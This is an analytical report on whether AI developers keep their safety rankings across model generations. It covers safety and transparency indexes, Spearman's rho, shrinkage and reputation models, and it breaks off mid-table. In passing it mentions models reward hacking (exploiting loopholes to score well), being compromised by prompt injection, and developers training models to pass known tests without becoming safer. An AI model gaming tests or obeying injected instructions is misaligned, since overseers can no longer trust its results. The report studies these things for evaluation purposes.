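# Do AI Developers Keep Their Safety Rankings from One Model Generation to the Next?

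## The question and how rankings are compared

A few outside organizations rank the developers of large AI models on safety. Some test whether a model will help with a crime or lie to its user, and others grade how the company manages risk. Companies replace their models every few months, so a ranking soon describes older models, and people who still rely on it are assuming that the order of the companies has not changed.

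The order has held in one well-known ranking, at least at the top. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of experts grade companies' safety practices for its AI Safety Index. In the summer edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic came first with 2.64 grade points, OpenAI second with 2.10 and Google DeepMind third with 1.76. Fortune (2025) reported the same three in the same order for the winter edition. They kept that order in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published the following July, with 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 points.

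The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a checklist that university researchers use to score what companies disclose about their models. Six companies have appeared in all three editions. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025) reports that Meta and OpenAI led those six in 2023 but were last and second-to-last by 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, went from second-to-last to first.

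Part of this contrast may reflect changes in the indexes rather than in the companies. The summer 2026 safety index carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, while *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only 9 of 100 unchanged. The safety index's ranking was also stable only in the top three places. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth to fourth between the last two editions while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Still, the difference between a near-reversal among six companies and an unchanged order at the top of another list is large enough to need explaining.

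### Why it matters whether the order lasts

A new model has no track record, so a hospital that wants an assistant for its staff, or a regulator deciding which release to examine first, knows little about it except who made it. The developer's name helps them judge the model's safety only if developers differ in safety and those differences carry over to their next models.

It is fairly clear that AI developers differ in safety at a given moment. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four leading models by what it cost to find an attack that reliably defeats their safeguards. It reported in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) that this cost was more than a hundred times higher for the most robust model than for the least robust. A gap that large would matter when choosing a supplier. But the comparison covers only four models in one month,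 so it cannot show whether the same companies will be strong or weak with their next models.

The answer also matters to the people who publish rankings. In a two-page summary of its index, the Future of Life Institute (2026) describes the purpose as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". People use a company's reputation to judge how it will behave in the future, so if the order changed with every release, a company would be getting credit or blame for a model that its customers had stopped using. But if the pressure works, companies at the bottom improve and climb, which makes the ranking less stable. An order that never changes could mean that the leaders are dependable, or that no company below them is responding to the pressure.

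eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the grades do not certify how safely an individual model performs in use. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), from the Brazilian magazine Exame, says the transparency scores measure what a company discloses, not how good its model is. Exame suggests using them to work out what to ask a supplier, such as what data went into the model and who watches for problems after launch. The scores would still serve this limited purpose if the ranks turned out to be unstable.

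### Developers, flagships and generations

In this report, a developer is the firm that trains and releases a model. Its flagship is the most capable model it offers at the time of an assessment. A model generation is a new main release that replaces the developer's earlier one, and smaller updates do not count.

These definitions are hard to apply. Wan and colleagues chose each developer's flagship model as of May 2025 by weighing how much the developer had spent on it, what it could do and how much it affected society. They selected o3 for OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 for Google, Claude 4 for Anthropic and Llama 4 for Meta. They published the scores in December, seven months later.

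Developers release models at different times, so a test on any fixed date compares one firm's new model with another firm's model that is due for replacement. The Future of Life Institute chose the companies for its summer 2026 edition using a capability leaderboard from April 11, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 model after that date. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi's weekly post *AI #195* listed recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That month Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used capability index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). A safety test run a few weeks earlier would have compared different flagship models.

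Even a model's release date can be unclear. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026, but that a group of "trusted partners" had access earlier, at the US government's request. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. Whether Fable 5 was Anthropic's flagship in mid-June depends on whether a flagship must be available to customers.

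A developer's rank can also depend on which of its models is compared. Most large developers sell several at once, from small and cheap to large and expensive, and these tiers may not behave alike. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports figures from a tracker run by the security startup Gray Swan. On reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, against 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best of all, with attackers compromising it 2.3% of the time. Google looks very bad on the first figure and excellent on the second. Both the model and the test differ between them, so it is unclear which makes the difference, but anyone who wants a single rank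 for Google has to choose one model and one test.

Developers can also change a model without changing its name. To know which version they are using, customers then need a versioning protocol, which is a published set of rules for how the developer labels and retires versions. Wan and colleagues found no such protocol at six of their thirteen companies: Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. All thirteen publish a change log, but an outside tester may still struggle to establish that two results obtained months apart come from the same model.

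Finally, users usually interact with more than the model. Developers often add filters, separate programs that screen requests and answers, and can tighten or loosen them overnight without changing the model. They can also give different users different access. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users, so those users and the general public get different products from the same firm. A misuse test therefore measures a model together with its filters, on a particular day and through a particular kind of account.

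For these reasons, clean comparisons of one generation with the next are rare. The published data mostly allow comparisons between editions of an assessment. Editions published close together may assess the same model from a developer twice, and editions a year apart may miss a generation.

### What the assessments measure

Misuse robustness is how well a model and its filters refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. For example, a robust system refuses someone who asks how to make a nerve agent, and refuses again when they claim to need the details for a novel. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful attempts that obtain a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer. A model could reach zero by refusing everything, so careful testers also count over-refusal, which is refusing legitimate requests, such as a nurse asking for the maximum safe dose of a common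 painkiller.

A model is honest if it does not state what it represents as false. For example, a model might read a contract and correctly report that the contract has no cancellation clause. If the company using the model then instructs it to reassure customers, and it tells the next customer that they can cancel at any time, that answer is dishonest. If the model had instead misread the contract, the same answer would be inaccurate but not dishonest. A test that only checks answers against the facts would mark both answers wrong without distinguishing between them.

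Safety practices are characteristics of the company, such as whether it has a policy that tells employees how to report a safety concern and protects them when they do. The Future of Life Institute's panel looks at whether such a policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

Developers' ranks are steady in the safety index, at least for its top three, but not in the transparency index, although both score companies' practices. Ranks on practices might be expected to be the steadiest, because a whistleblowing policy stays in force until somebody rewrites it, whereas each new round of training can change how a model responds to a disguised request. Transparency ranks probably move more because companies have to do much of their disclosure afresh for every flagship model. Stanford HAI points out that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and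 one such omission can lower a developer's score by many points at once.

### Keeping a rank and keeping a score

Rank stability is the degree to which developers keep the same order when their next models or practices are assessed. Scores can change while ranks stay the same. Between summer 2025 and summer 2026, all three leaders of the safety index gained points, Google DeepMind the most with 0.25, and none of them changed place. OpenAI also stayed second between the last two editions, even though its letter grade fell from C+ to C.

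The transparency index shows the reverse. Its average was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and about 41 in 2025, after a rise to 58 in between, though the list of companies also changed. Some companies' scores changed much more than the average between 2023 and 2025. Meta, which led the 2023 edition, fell from 54 to 31, while Amazon rose from 12 to 39 and AI21 Labs from 25 to 66.

A buyer choosing among existing suppliers mostly needs the order, while a regulator who wants to know whether any of the products is safe enough needs the scores, since the company in first place could have only a C+. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade companies against absolute standards rather than against each other, so all the companies' scores can rise or fall together.

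Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps between scores. In summer 2026, Meta placed fourth with 1.32 points, followed by the Chinese developers Z.ai with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud with 0.87. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swapping places would mean almost nothing, while Meta and Z.ai swapping would require a substantial change in scores, yet either swap would move each developer by one place.

Rankings can also mislead when the list of companies changes. AI21 Labs was third among the thirteen companies in the 2025 transparency index, behind IBM and Writer, but first among the six that the researchers had scored every year. A newcomer can push an older entrant down the ranking even if neither company has changed. A proper comparison of two editions drops every company that appears in only one of them and ranks the rest again.

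### Spearman's rho

The usual way to put a number on the agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rho. It is 1 when the order is identical, 0 when there is no relation and −1 when the order is reversed. For n firms without ties, the formula is

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a firm's two ranks. Squaring makes a fall count the same as a climb and gives long moves much more weight than short ones.

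Take five invented firms, with attack success rates for an old and a new generation of models:

| Firm | Old rate | New rate | Old rank | New rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10% | 4% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Birch | 20% | 9% | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Cedar | 30% | 6% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dogwood | 45% | 25% | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Elm | 60% | 12% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With n = 5 the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120, so rho = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Rho is below 1 because two pairs of neighbouring firms swapped ranks. It does not reflect the improvement in rates, which every firm cut by at least 40%.

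The constants in the formula fix the scale of rho. A complete reversal gives the largest possible sum of d², which is n(n² − 1)/3, or 40 for five firms, so rho is 1 − 240/120 = −1. Randomly drawn orders give half that sum on average, which corresponds to a rho of 0. When firms tie, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on letter grades in winter 2025 with a C+ each, the usual method is to give each firm the average of the places they share and compute an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

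With so few firms, even a high rho is weak evidence. Five firms can be ranked in only 120 different orders, and 8 of those give a rho of 0.8 or more, so random ordering would produce a rho at least as high as the table's about once in fifteen tries. Noise in the tests can also lower rho by changing the order of firms that have not really changed.

A single firm can also change the result substantially. Suppose Alder drops from first to last, while the other four firms keep their order and each move up one place. Alder contributes 16 to the sum of squared rank differences and the others contribute 1 each, for a total of 20, which makes rho exactly 0. That is the average value random shuffling would give, even though four of the five firms are still in the same order.

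## When a developer's past rank predicts its next model

A developer that drops from second place to fifth may have let its safety work slip, it may have released one unusually weak model, or the test may have been noisy. Rho cannot separate these explanations because it measures only how far the order changed, but a simple statistical model can, given the right data.

### What a score is made of

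The model treats each safety score as a sum of four parts:

score = generation average + developer effect + model effect + test noise

The generation average is the same for every firm and rises if the whole industry improves. The developer effect is specific to a firm and carries over to its next model. A team that is good at finding weaknesses before release would contribute to it. The model effect applies to a single model and could arise, for example, if a training run happened to leave that model easy to persuade. Test noise is whatever would change if the tester repeated the same kind of test on the same model with new prompts.

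In *League tables and their limitations* (1996), the statisticians Goldstein and Spiegelhalter used a model of this kind to compare schools. They treated a student's exam score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the school, and a remainder specific to the student.

Let A be the variance of the developer effect, B the variance of the model effect and E the variance of the noise. A variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so A is large if developers differ a lot. If the three parts are unrelated to one another, the scores in any one generation have a variance of A + B + E. Two successive models from the same developer share only the developer effect, so the covariance of their scores (how far they vary together) is A. Dividing this by the product of the two standard deviations, each of which is √(A + B + E), gives

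expected correlation between generations = A / (A + B + E)

If the tester instead tests the same model twice, the two scores share the model effect as well:

expected correlation on retesting = (A + B) / (A + B + E)

The retest correlation is the reliability ceiling, the highest correlation between generations that a noisy test could show if nothing real had changed. Dividing the observed correlation between generations by this ceiling corrects for the noise and gives A / (A + B), the share of the real differences between models that comes from the firm.

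If A = 4, B = 2 and E = 2, the correlation between generations is 4/8 = 0.50, the ceiling is 6/8 = 0.75, and their ratio is 0.67. Two thirds of the real differences therefore come from the developer and persist across releases. The 0.50 alone could suggest that only half persist, because noise lowers the correlation.

Other values of A, B and E would also give 0.50. If A = 4, B = 4 and E = 0, the test is perfect and only half of the real differences come from the firm. If A = 4, B = 0 and E = 4, all of the real differences come from the firm, but the test is poor. The retest correlation would be 1.00 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, so a publisher who never retests a model cannot tell which case applies.

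These are ordinary correlations of scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution and there are many developers, the matching values of Spearman's rho are slightly lower, at 0.48 and 0.73. With a correlation of 0.50, a developer that outscores another on this generation has a two in three chance of doing so again on the next.

### How far to believe a lead

Suppose a developer's latest model scored 6 points above average. With the same variances, the best estimate for its next model is 0.50 × 6 = 3 points above average. The best estimate for the tested model is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 points above average, because its own model effect still applies. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. It pulls an extreme score toward the average by an amount that depends on how much of the score is likely to last. A buyer signing a contract for today's model should therefore shrink the score less than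 one who will move to each new model as it comes out.

Even the shrunken estimate is typically off by about 2.4 points in either direction, so a firm expected to score 3 points above average on its next model still has roughly a one-in-nine chance of scoring below average.

A longer record improves the prediction because model effects and noise partly average out. If the firm averaged 6 points above the mean over two generations, the buyer can expect its next model to score 4 points above the mean, two thirds of the past lead. Testing with more prompts reduces only the noise. With these variances, a second generation of scores improves the prediction exactly as much as unlimited prompts on the first.

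Shrinkage also applies at the bottom. A developer that scored 6 points below average should score about 3 below with its next model, even if it has changed nothing. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter warn that apparent improvements among low-ranked institutions may be only regression to the mean. An organization that publishes a ranking to put pressure on the worst firms is likely to see some of them improve in the next edition, and could easily take credit for it.

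### When the developer effect drifts

The calculation so far assumes that the developer effect is permanent, but staff leave and priorities change. If 80% of the effect instead survives each new generation, and fresh changes keep the spread among firms the same, the expected correlation is 0.40 with the next generation, 0.32 with the one after and about 0.26 with the third. A 6-point lead would then be expected to shrink to 2.4 points, then 1.9, then 1.5.

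One way to detect drift is to compare scores across several generations. If the differences between developers are permanent, scores three generations apart should agree as closely as scores from neighbouring generations. Agreement that falls with distance means the developers are changing.

An observer who follows a drifting firm should keep updating. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, worked out how much weight old evidence deserves once this process has settled down. Call the variance of the change in ability each period D, the variance of everything else that disturbs the result N, and their ratio r = D/N. The share of weight that stays on the old estimate is

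1 + r/2 − √(r²/4 + r)

When predicting a developer's next model, the disturbance variance N includes both the model effect and the test noise, so N = 2 + 2 = 4. If the developer effect changes with a variance of D = 1 per generation, then r = D/N = 0.25 and the old estimate gets a weight of 0.61. The newest score gets 0.39, the one before it 0.24, and the score three generations before the newest 0.09. If D were as large as N, the old estimate would get a weight of 0.38.

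Publication delays make this worse. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter looked at English A-levels, the exams students take at about 18. If a school's results are adjusted for its students' earlier grades, they can at best guide students who enter three years after those who earned them. They add that rankings can speed up the change, since a school with good results attracts more applicants and can select among them.

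### What six to nine firms can show

In most rankings of AI developers, only six to nine firms can be compared across editions. The table shows how high rho must be for chance alone to produce a value at least that high less than 5% of the time. The values come from *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*, a table on the University of York's website.

| Firms | Threshold if only agreement counts (one-sided) | Threshold if reversal counts too (two-sided) |
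|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.829 | 0.886 |
| 7 | 0.714 | 0.786 |
| 8 | 0.643 | 0.738 |
| 9 | 0.600 | 0.700 |

Ramsey (1989) noted in *Critical Values for Spearman's Rank Order Correlation* that introductory textbooks print inaccurate versions of such tables, so one row is worth checking by hand. Six firms can be ranked in 720 orders. One is identical to the old order, five differ by a single swap of neighbours, and six differ by two separate swaps of neighbours. Only these 12 orders, 1.7% of the total, have a rho of 0.886 or more. Counting equally strong reversals doubles the share to 3.3%. The next possible value of rho is 0.829, and 21 orders reach or exceed it. They make up 2.9% of the total, or 5.8% with reversals, which is just over the 5% limit for the two-sided test.

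With six firms, a ranking that changes by more than two swaps of neighbours fails the two-sided test. In the worked example, where two thirds of the real differences are due to the firm, rho would be somewhat below 0.5 on average. Most comparisons of six to nine firms would therefore miss the threshold even though the developer effect is large. A non-significant rho from so few firms is very weak evidence that past rank has no predictive value.

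Even a statistically significant rho is not very precise with so few firms. For eight firms and a rho of 0.74, a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.95, or from almost no persistence to an almost fixed order. Combining several pairs of generations narrows the interval, but by less than it would if the pairs were independent, because the same few firms appear in every pair.

*Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units*, a hospital comparison of about the same size, followed nine units for six years. The units' ranks had wide, overlapping confidence intervals and changed substantially from year to year. The study concluded that such annual tables were unreliable for comparing hospitals.

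### Why close scores give fragile ranks

If two developers' models had true attack success rates of 10% and 12%, and a tester tried a separately drawn set of 200 harmful prompts on each, the worse model would score better about one time in four. The tester would need nearly 1,900 prompts per model for a 2-point difference to exceed the usual 95% margin of error. When several developers have rates this close, their order in any one test is largely due to chance.

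New York State has published the death rates of named surgeons' heart bypass patients, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter report that 46% of the surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other in one year, compared with the 50% expected from pure chance. If the scores were roughly normal, 46% implies a correlation between years of only about 0.13. With the worked example's correlation of 0.50, a third would have moved. The researchers who first reported the figure used it to question the state's adjustment method, but Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought such movement was inevitable in any ranking of people who perform about equally well. Either explanation would produce the same unstable list, and the same ambiguity arises when AI developers change places.

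Changes are harder to establish than levels because a change includes the noise from two measurements. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter could distinguish a few of the best schools in one English education authority from the worst by their two-year average, but could not distinguish any of the schools by how much they had changed between the two years.

*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) and *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) express the uncertainty in a rank as a confidence set, built from differences between pairs. To place one developer among eight, an analyst would compare its score with each of the other seven and put a margin of error around each difference. The margins have to be wide enough to hold for all seven comparisons at once. To set them, the analyst simulates the test's random error many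 times and records the largest error in each run. If one rival is clearly better and three are clearly worse, the developer's rank is somewhere from second to fifth.

This method can give fairly clear answers. Mogstad and colleagues found that rankings were fairly robust for countries by students' test scores, but not for American neighbourhoods by how far poor children rise in income. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility Across Neighborhoods* (2022), a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, describes a housing programme around Seattle that helped families move to areas ranked in the top third. Of 397 areas, all but two could plausibly have belonged in the top third.

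The approach relies on large samples. For polls in which each respondent picks one party, *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) gives a version that holds at any sample size.

Shrinkage can make ranks less certain. When Goldstein and Spiegelhalter applied it to teenage conception rates in Scottish health districts, the estimate for each district became more accurate, but the estimates also moved closer together, so their order was harder to establish.

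A confidence set built from one test's random error applies only to the models in that test. That error does not include the model effect, so even if a developer's current rank is almost certain, its next model's rank could be much less certain.

### Why a firm would keep its quality up

The variance model assumes a developer effect but does not explain it. Economists have asked why a firm would maintain quality that customers cannot see directly, and their answers bear on how long we should expect a good rank to last.

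In Holmstrom's model, a manager's output is the sum of ability, effort and noise. Employers see only the output and pay in advance what they expect it to be worth. The manager works hard to look more able. Employers allow for this, so they aren't fooled, but a manager who slacked off would look less able than they are. If ability never changes, employers eventually learn it, new results hardly change their opinion, and effort fades toward zero. The manager keeps working if ability drifts, because employers always have more to learn. Effort is higher when ability drifts more, when output is a more accurate signal of ability, and when the manager cares more about the future. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some errors in the mathematics and finds that the results stay qualitatively the same.

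If developers behave like this manager, a settled reputation does little to motivate them. A firm that everyone already believes to be the safest gains little from another good result. Drift makes old ratings less useful to buyers, but it also gives the firm a reason to keep trying.

In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, Mailath and Samuelson (2001) assume two types of firm. Inept firms can only make a low effort, while competent firms can choose a high one, and customers get noisy signals of each firm's effort. Competent firms choose high effort to distinguish themselves from inept ones. Occasionally a firm leaves the market, and newcomers of both types compete to buy its reputation. An inept newcomer may buy a high reputation and use it up. Customers who judge by the name would keep trusting it for a while, much as they might keep trusting an AI developer after the people responsible for its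 safety record had left.

This turnover also keeps customers from ever being sure what type of firm they are dealing with. That uncertainty matters because, as Mailath, Cripps and Samuelson showed, reputations are temporary if a firm's type is fixed and customers see only noisy signals (Mailath 2007, *Reputation Effects*). A lasting reputation needs some source of new uncertainty.

In *Reputation for Quality*, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013) model a firm that can invest in quality or stop investing. Of these models, this one probably fits an AI developer best, because quality lasts for a time and then becomes obsolete. The working version (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) assumes that a product is either good or bad and that its quality becomes obsolete at random times. The firm's investment at that moment determines whether the new quality is good. If quality became obsolete on average once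 every two generations, the old quality would have a 61% chance of surviving one generation and a 22% chance of surviving three.

How much a firm invests in quality depends on how customers learn about that quality. If they learn only from breakdowns that reveal bad quality, a firm with a high reputation has a lot to lose and keeps investing, while a firm with a low one has little to protect and stops. Their reputations diverge, and the ranking tends to last. If customers learn only from breakthroughs that reveal good quality, low-ranked firms invest because a breakthrough would raise them to the top. High-ranked firms don't, because a breakthrough would do nothing for them. Reputations then converge, and in the long run customers can't infer anything from a firm's starting position. Reputations also converge when customers get a steady stream of imperfect information and investment is cheap.

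Some evidence from outside AI supports the breakdown case. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, which found that eBay sellers became more likely to receive further negative feedback after a first negative comment, and also more likely to leave. For AI developers, the model's prediction depends on the kind of information. Jailbreaks and accidents resemble breakdowns, which should preserve the order until a leader has one, while regular test scores resemble the steady stream, which should let the others catch up.

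Competition complicates this, because the model has only one firm. Hörner's *Reputation and Competition* shows that good firms may keep making an effort even after customers are convinced they are good, because disappointed customers can go elsewhere. That would help leaders stay ahead, though in his model the same threat eventually drives some good firms out of the market. A firm close to failure may stop investing, as happens in Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (2010) when a firm's reputation approaches the point at which it would leave the market.

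### Reused evidence and changed tests

An index can make developers look steadier than they are if a new edition reuses old evidence. Suppose each developer's new score is the average of last year's score and a fresh assessment of its next model. With variances of 4 for developers, 2 for models and 2 for measurement error, separate assessments of the two models have an expected correlation of 0.50. The averaged score has a variance of 6, and its covariance with last year's score is half of 8 plus half of 4, which is also 6. The expected correlation between editions is therefore 6/√(8 × 6) = 0.87. This is above the reliability ceiling of 0.75, and a correlation above the ceiling is a sign that the two editions share evidence. Testing the same model again with fresh prompts also overstates persistence, but only up to the ceiling.

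Changing the test, by contrast, can move ranks even when nothing else has changed. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter scored 325 English schools and colleges on the same exam results in two ways, by raw average and by an estimate adjusted for students' earlier grades. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.59. If an education ministry had published raw scores one year and adjusted scores the next, many schools would have moved a long way up or down without any change in their teaching. The Foundation Model Transparency Index changed most of its indicators in 2025, so its rankings could also have moved without any change in what developers disclosed.

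Scores can also shift because firms learn how a test works. After New York began publishing its surgical results, the share of patients with reported congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991. Recording more illness raises the number of deaths expected among a surgeon's patients, so the surgeon would look better with the same number of actual deaths. An AI developer could likewise train a model to refuse the prompts in a well-known test without making it safer against new ones.

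A publisher that changes its test can measure the effect of the change by running the old and new versions on the same models. If the old models are no longer available, it can still compare developers on the questions both versions share, as long as it collected new answers for each version.

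## Expert panels that grade safety practices

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index four times, in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The July 2026 edition seems to be the latest as of early December 2026, since the index page still shows its scores. The reviewers mostly grade what a company does rather than how its models behave. The index can therefore show whether companies keep their rank on safety practices, but it provides less evidence about their models.

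### How a company gets its grade

The institute's staff collect evidence on each company in six domains. Risk Assessment covers how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and whether it lets outsiders test them. Current Harms covers how the models behave in practice. Four of its nine indicators are scores on public safety benchmarks, and the others include user privacy and the company's record of incidents. Safety Frameworks covers the document in which a company sets out which dangers would make it add safeguards or halt work. The institute takes the indicators for this domain from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates the same documents.

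Existential Safety covers plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance & Accountability covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Information Sharing covers what a company discloses about its models, which voluntary agreements it has signed and how it lobbies on safety laws.

Each domain has four to ten indicators, which are specific points for the staff to check, such as whether a company pays people who find flaws in its safeguards. The staff search company documents, research papers and news reports, and send every company a questionnaire. In 2026, nearly half of the questions were about whistleblowing. The staff record their findings in grading sheets, which the institute publishes with links to the sources.

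The sheets then go to a panel of academics and policy specialists, who work as volunteers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), a summary of the second edition. Reviewers give each company a letter from A+ to F in the domains they know best, and the sheets explain the grades. For Risk Assessment in 2024, an A required a detailed understanding of all the risks from a company's systems, a C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, and an F meant the company had not seriously engaged with the task.

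The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so reviewers can weigh them differently. One could judge Meta's governance mainly by its whistleblowing policy, which is reasonably good on paper, while another could give more weight to Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

The staff convert the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. They average the reviewers' grades within each domain and then average the six domain scores with equal weight. In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), Anthropic's domain scores were 2.67, 2.83, 1.67, 1.57, 2.42 and 1.63, for an overall score of 2.13.

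Because the domains count equally, an indicator generally affects the overall score more when its domain has fewer indicators. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four governance indicators would make up about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing would make up under 2%.

The Future of Life Institute also publishes a letter grade for each overall score, and it seems to round down, so a C+ requires at least 2.3 points. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in summer 2026 because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28. The 2026 report's scorecard shows the C, but its running text still lists a C+. A difference of 0.03 points is too small to mean anything, so the numerical scores are a better basis for comparison than the letters.

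### What changed between editions

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Companies that answered the questionnaire | Last day of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | 2 | 27 November 2024 |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | 3 | 24 June 2025 |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | 5 | 8 November 2025 |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | 5 | 3 June 2026 |

The institute has added one company in each edition since the first: DeepSeek, then Alibaba Cloud, then the French developer Mistral. It made its largest changes to the indicators after the first edition, dropping several, including one on carbon offsets. In winter 2025 it replaced two tests of how well models resist attack with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, and expanded Information Sharing from six indicators to ten. In summer 2026 it added only the indicators on incidents and military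 use.

The panel's membership has changed slowly. The researchers Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj and the campaigner Sneha Revanur have served on all four panels. Six of the seven reviewers in 2026 had also served on the previous panel.

The evidence cutoffs for consecutive editions were four and a half to seven months apart, and companies do not always replace their flagship models that quickly. The winter 2025 cutoff came just before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so that edition covered neither model. xAI released Grok 4 just after the summer 2025 scoring, and the institute criticized the company over Grok 4 in each of the next two editions. Any change in xAI's rank between those two editions may therefore have happened within one model generation.

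### The overall ranking

| Developer | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
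| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The same three companies have led all four editions. Their order has changed once, in July 2025, when OpenAI passed Google DeepMind. The institute's press release was headlined *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025).

For the companies that neighbouring editions have in common, the ranks agree as follows:

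| Editions compared | Companies in both | Sum of d² | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and summer 2025 | 6 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Summer 2025 and winter 2025 | 7 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Winter 2025 and summer 2026 | 8 | 18 | 0.79 |

The second and third values exceed the two-sided thresholds for seven and eight companies, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone. The first is below even the one-sided threshold of 0.829 for six companies.

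If companies' practices were drifting, editions further apart should agree less. For the six companies in all four editions, rho is 0.77, 0.94 and 0.77 between neighbouring editions, and 0.77 between the first and the last. There is no sign of drift, although with six companies only a large drift would show.

All of these figures depend heavily on the three leaders. In the last comparison, a random order of the eight companies would put the same three on top in the same order only once in 336 times (8 × 7 × 6). For the other five companies, rho between winter 2025 and summer 2026 is only 0.10, and nearly half of all random orders would give a rho at least that high. If the top three had kept their places and the other five had landed in a random order, rho for all eight would have averaged 0.76. The actual rho of 0.79 is only slightly higher, so it provides almost no evidence about whether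 the lower companies keep their places.

The five lowest-scoring companies were very close together in winter 2025. xAI in fourth place was 0.19 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud in eighth (1.17 to 0.98), while Google DeepMind was 0.91 points ahead of xAI. If all eight reviewers had graded every domain, one reviewer grading a company a full letter lower in one domain would have lowered its score by 0.02 points, which was the gap between Z.ai and Meta. Reviewers usually grade only some of the domains, so each one's influence was probably greater.

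The ordinary correlation between the scores in the last two editions is 0.96. Unlike rho, this measure accounts for the size of the gaps between scores. So the index has consistently separated a strong group from a weak one, but the order within the weak group has been much less stable.

DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in under five months and had fallen to 0.47 seven months later. A swing that large in both directions suggests that the panel's treatment of the company changed, though its practices could also have improved and then worsened. DeepSeek ranked last among the seven companies in both 2025 editions, even though it gained 0.65 points between them, more than any other company.

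By summer 2026 the same five companies' scores had spread out, ranging from Meta's 1.32 to DeepSeek's 0.47. Meta was 0.44 points ahead of Z.ai, so a fall below Z.ai in the next edition would be much more informative than their earlier changes in rank.

### Ranks within the domains

A company can keep the same overall rank while its grades in individual domains change. The table gives the three leaders' letter grades in the four editions, oldest first. The last column compares all eight companies' ranks in winter 2025 and summer 2026, with companies that have the same grade sharing a rank.

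| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Rho, eight companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+, C+, B, C+ | C, C, B, C+ | C, C-, C+, C+ | 0.74 |
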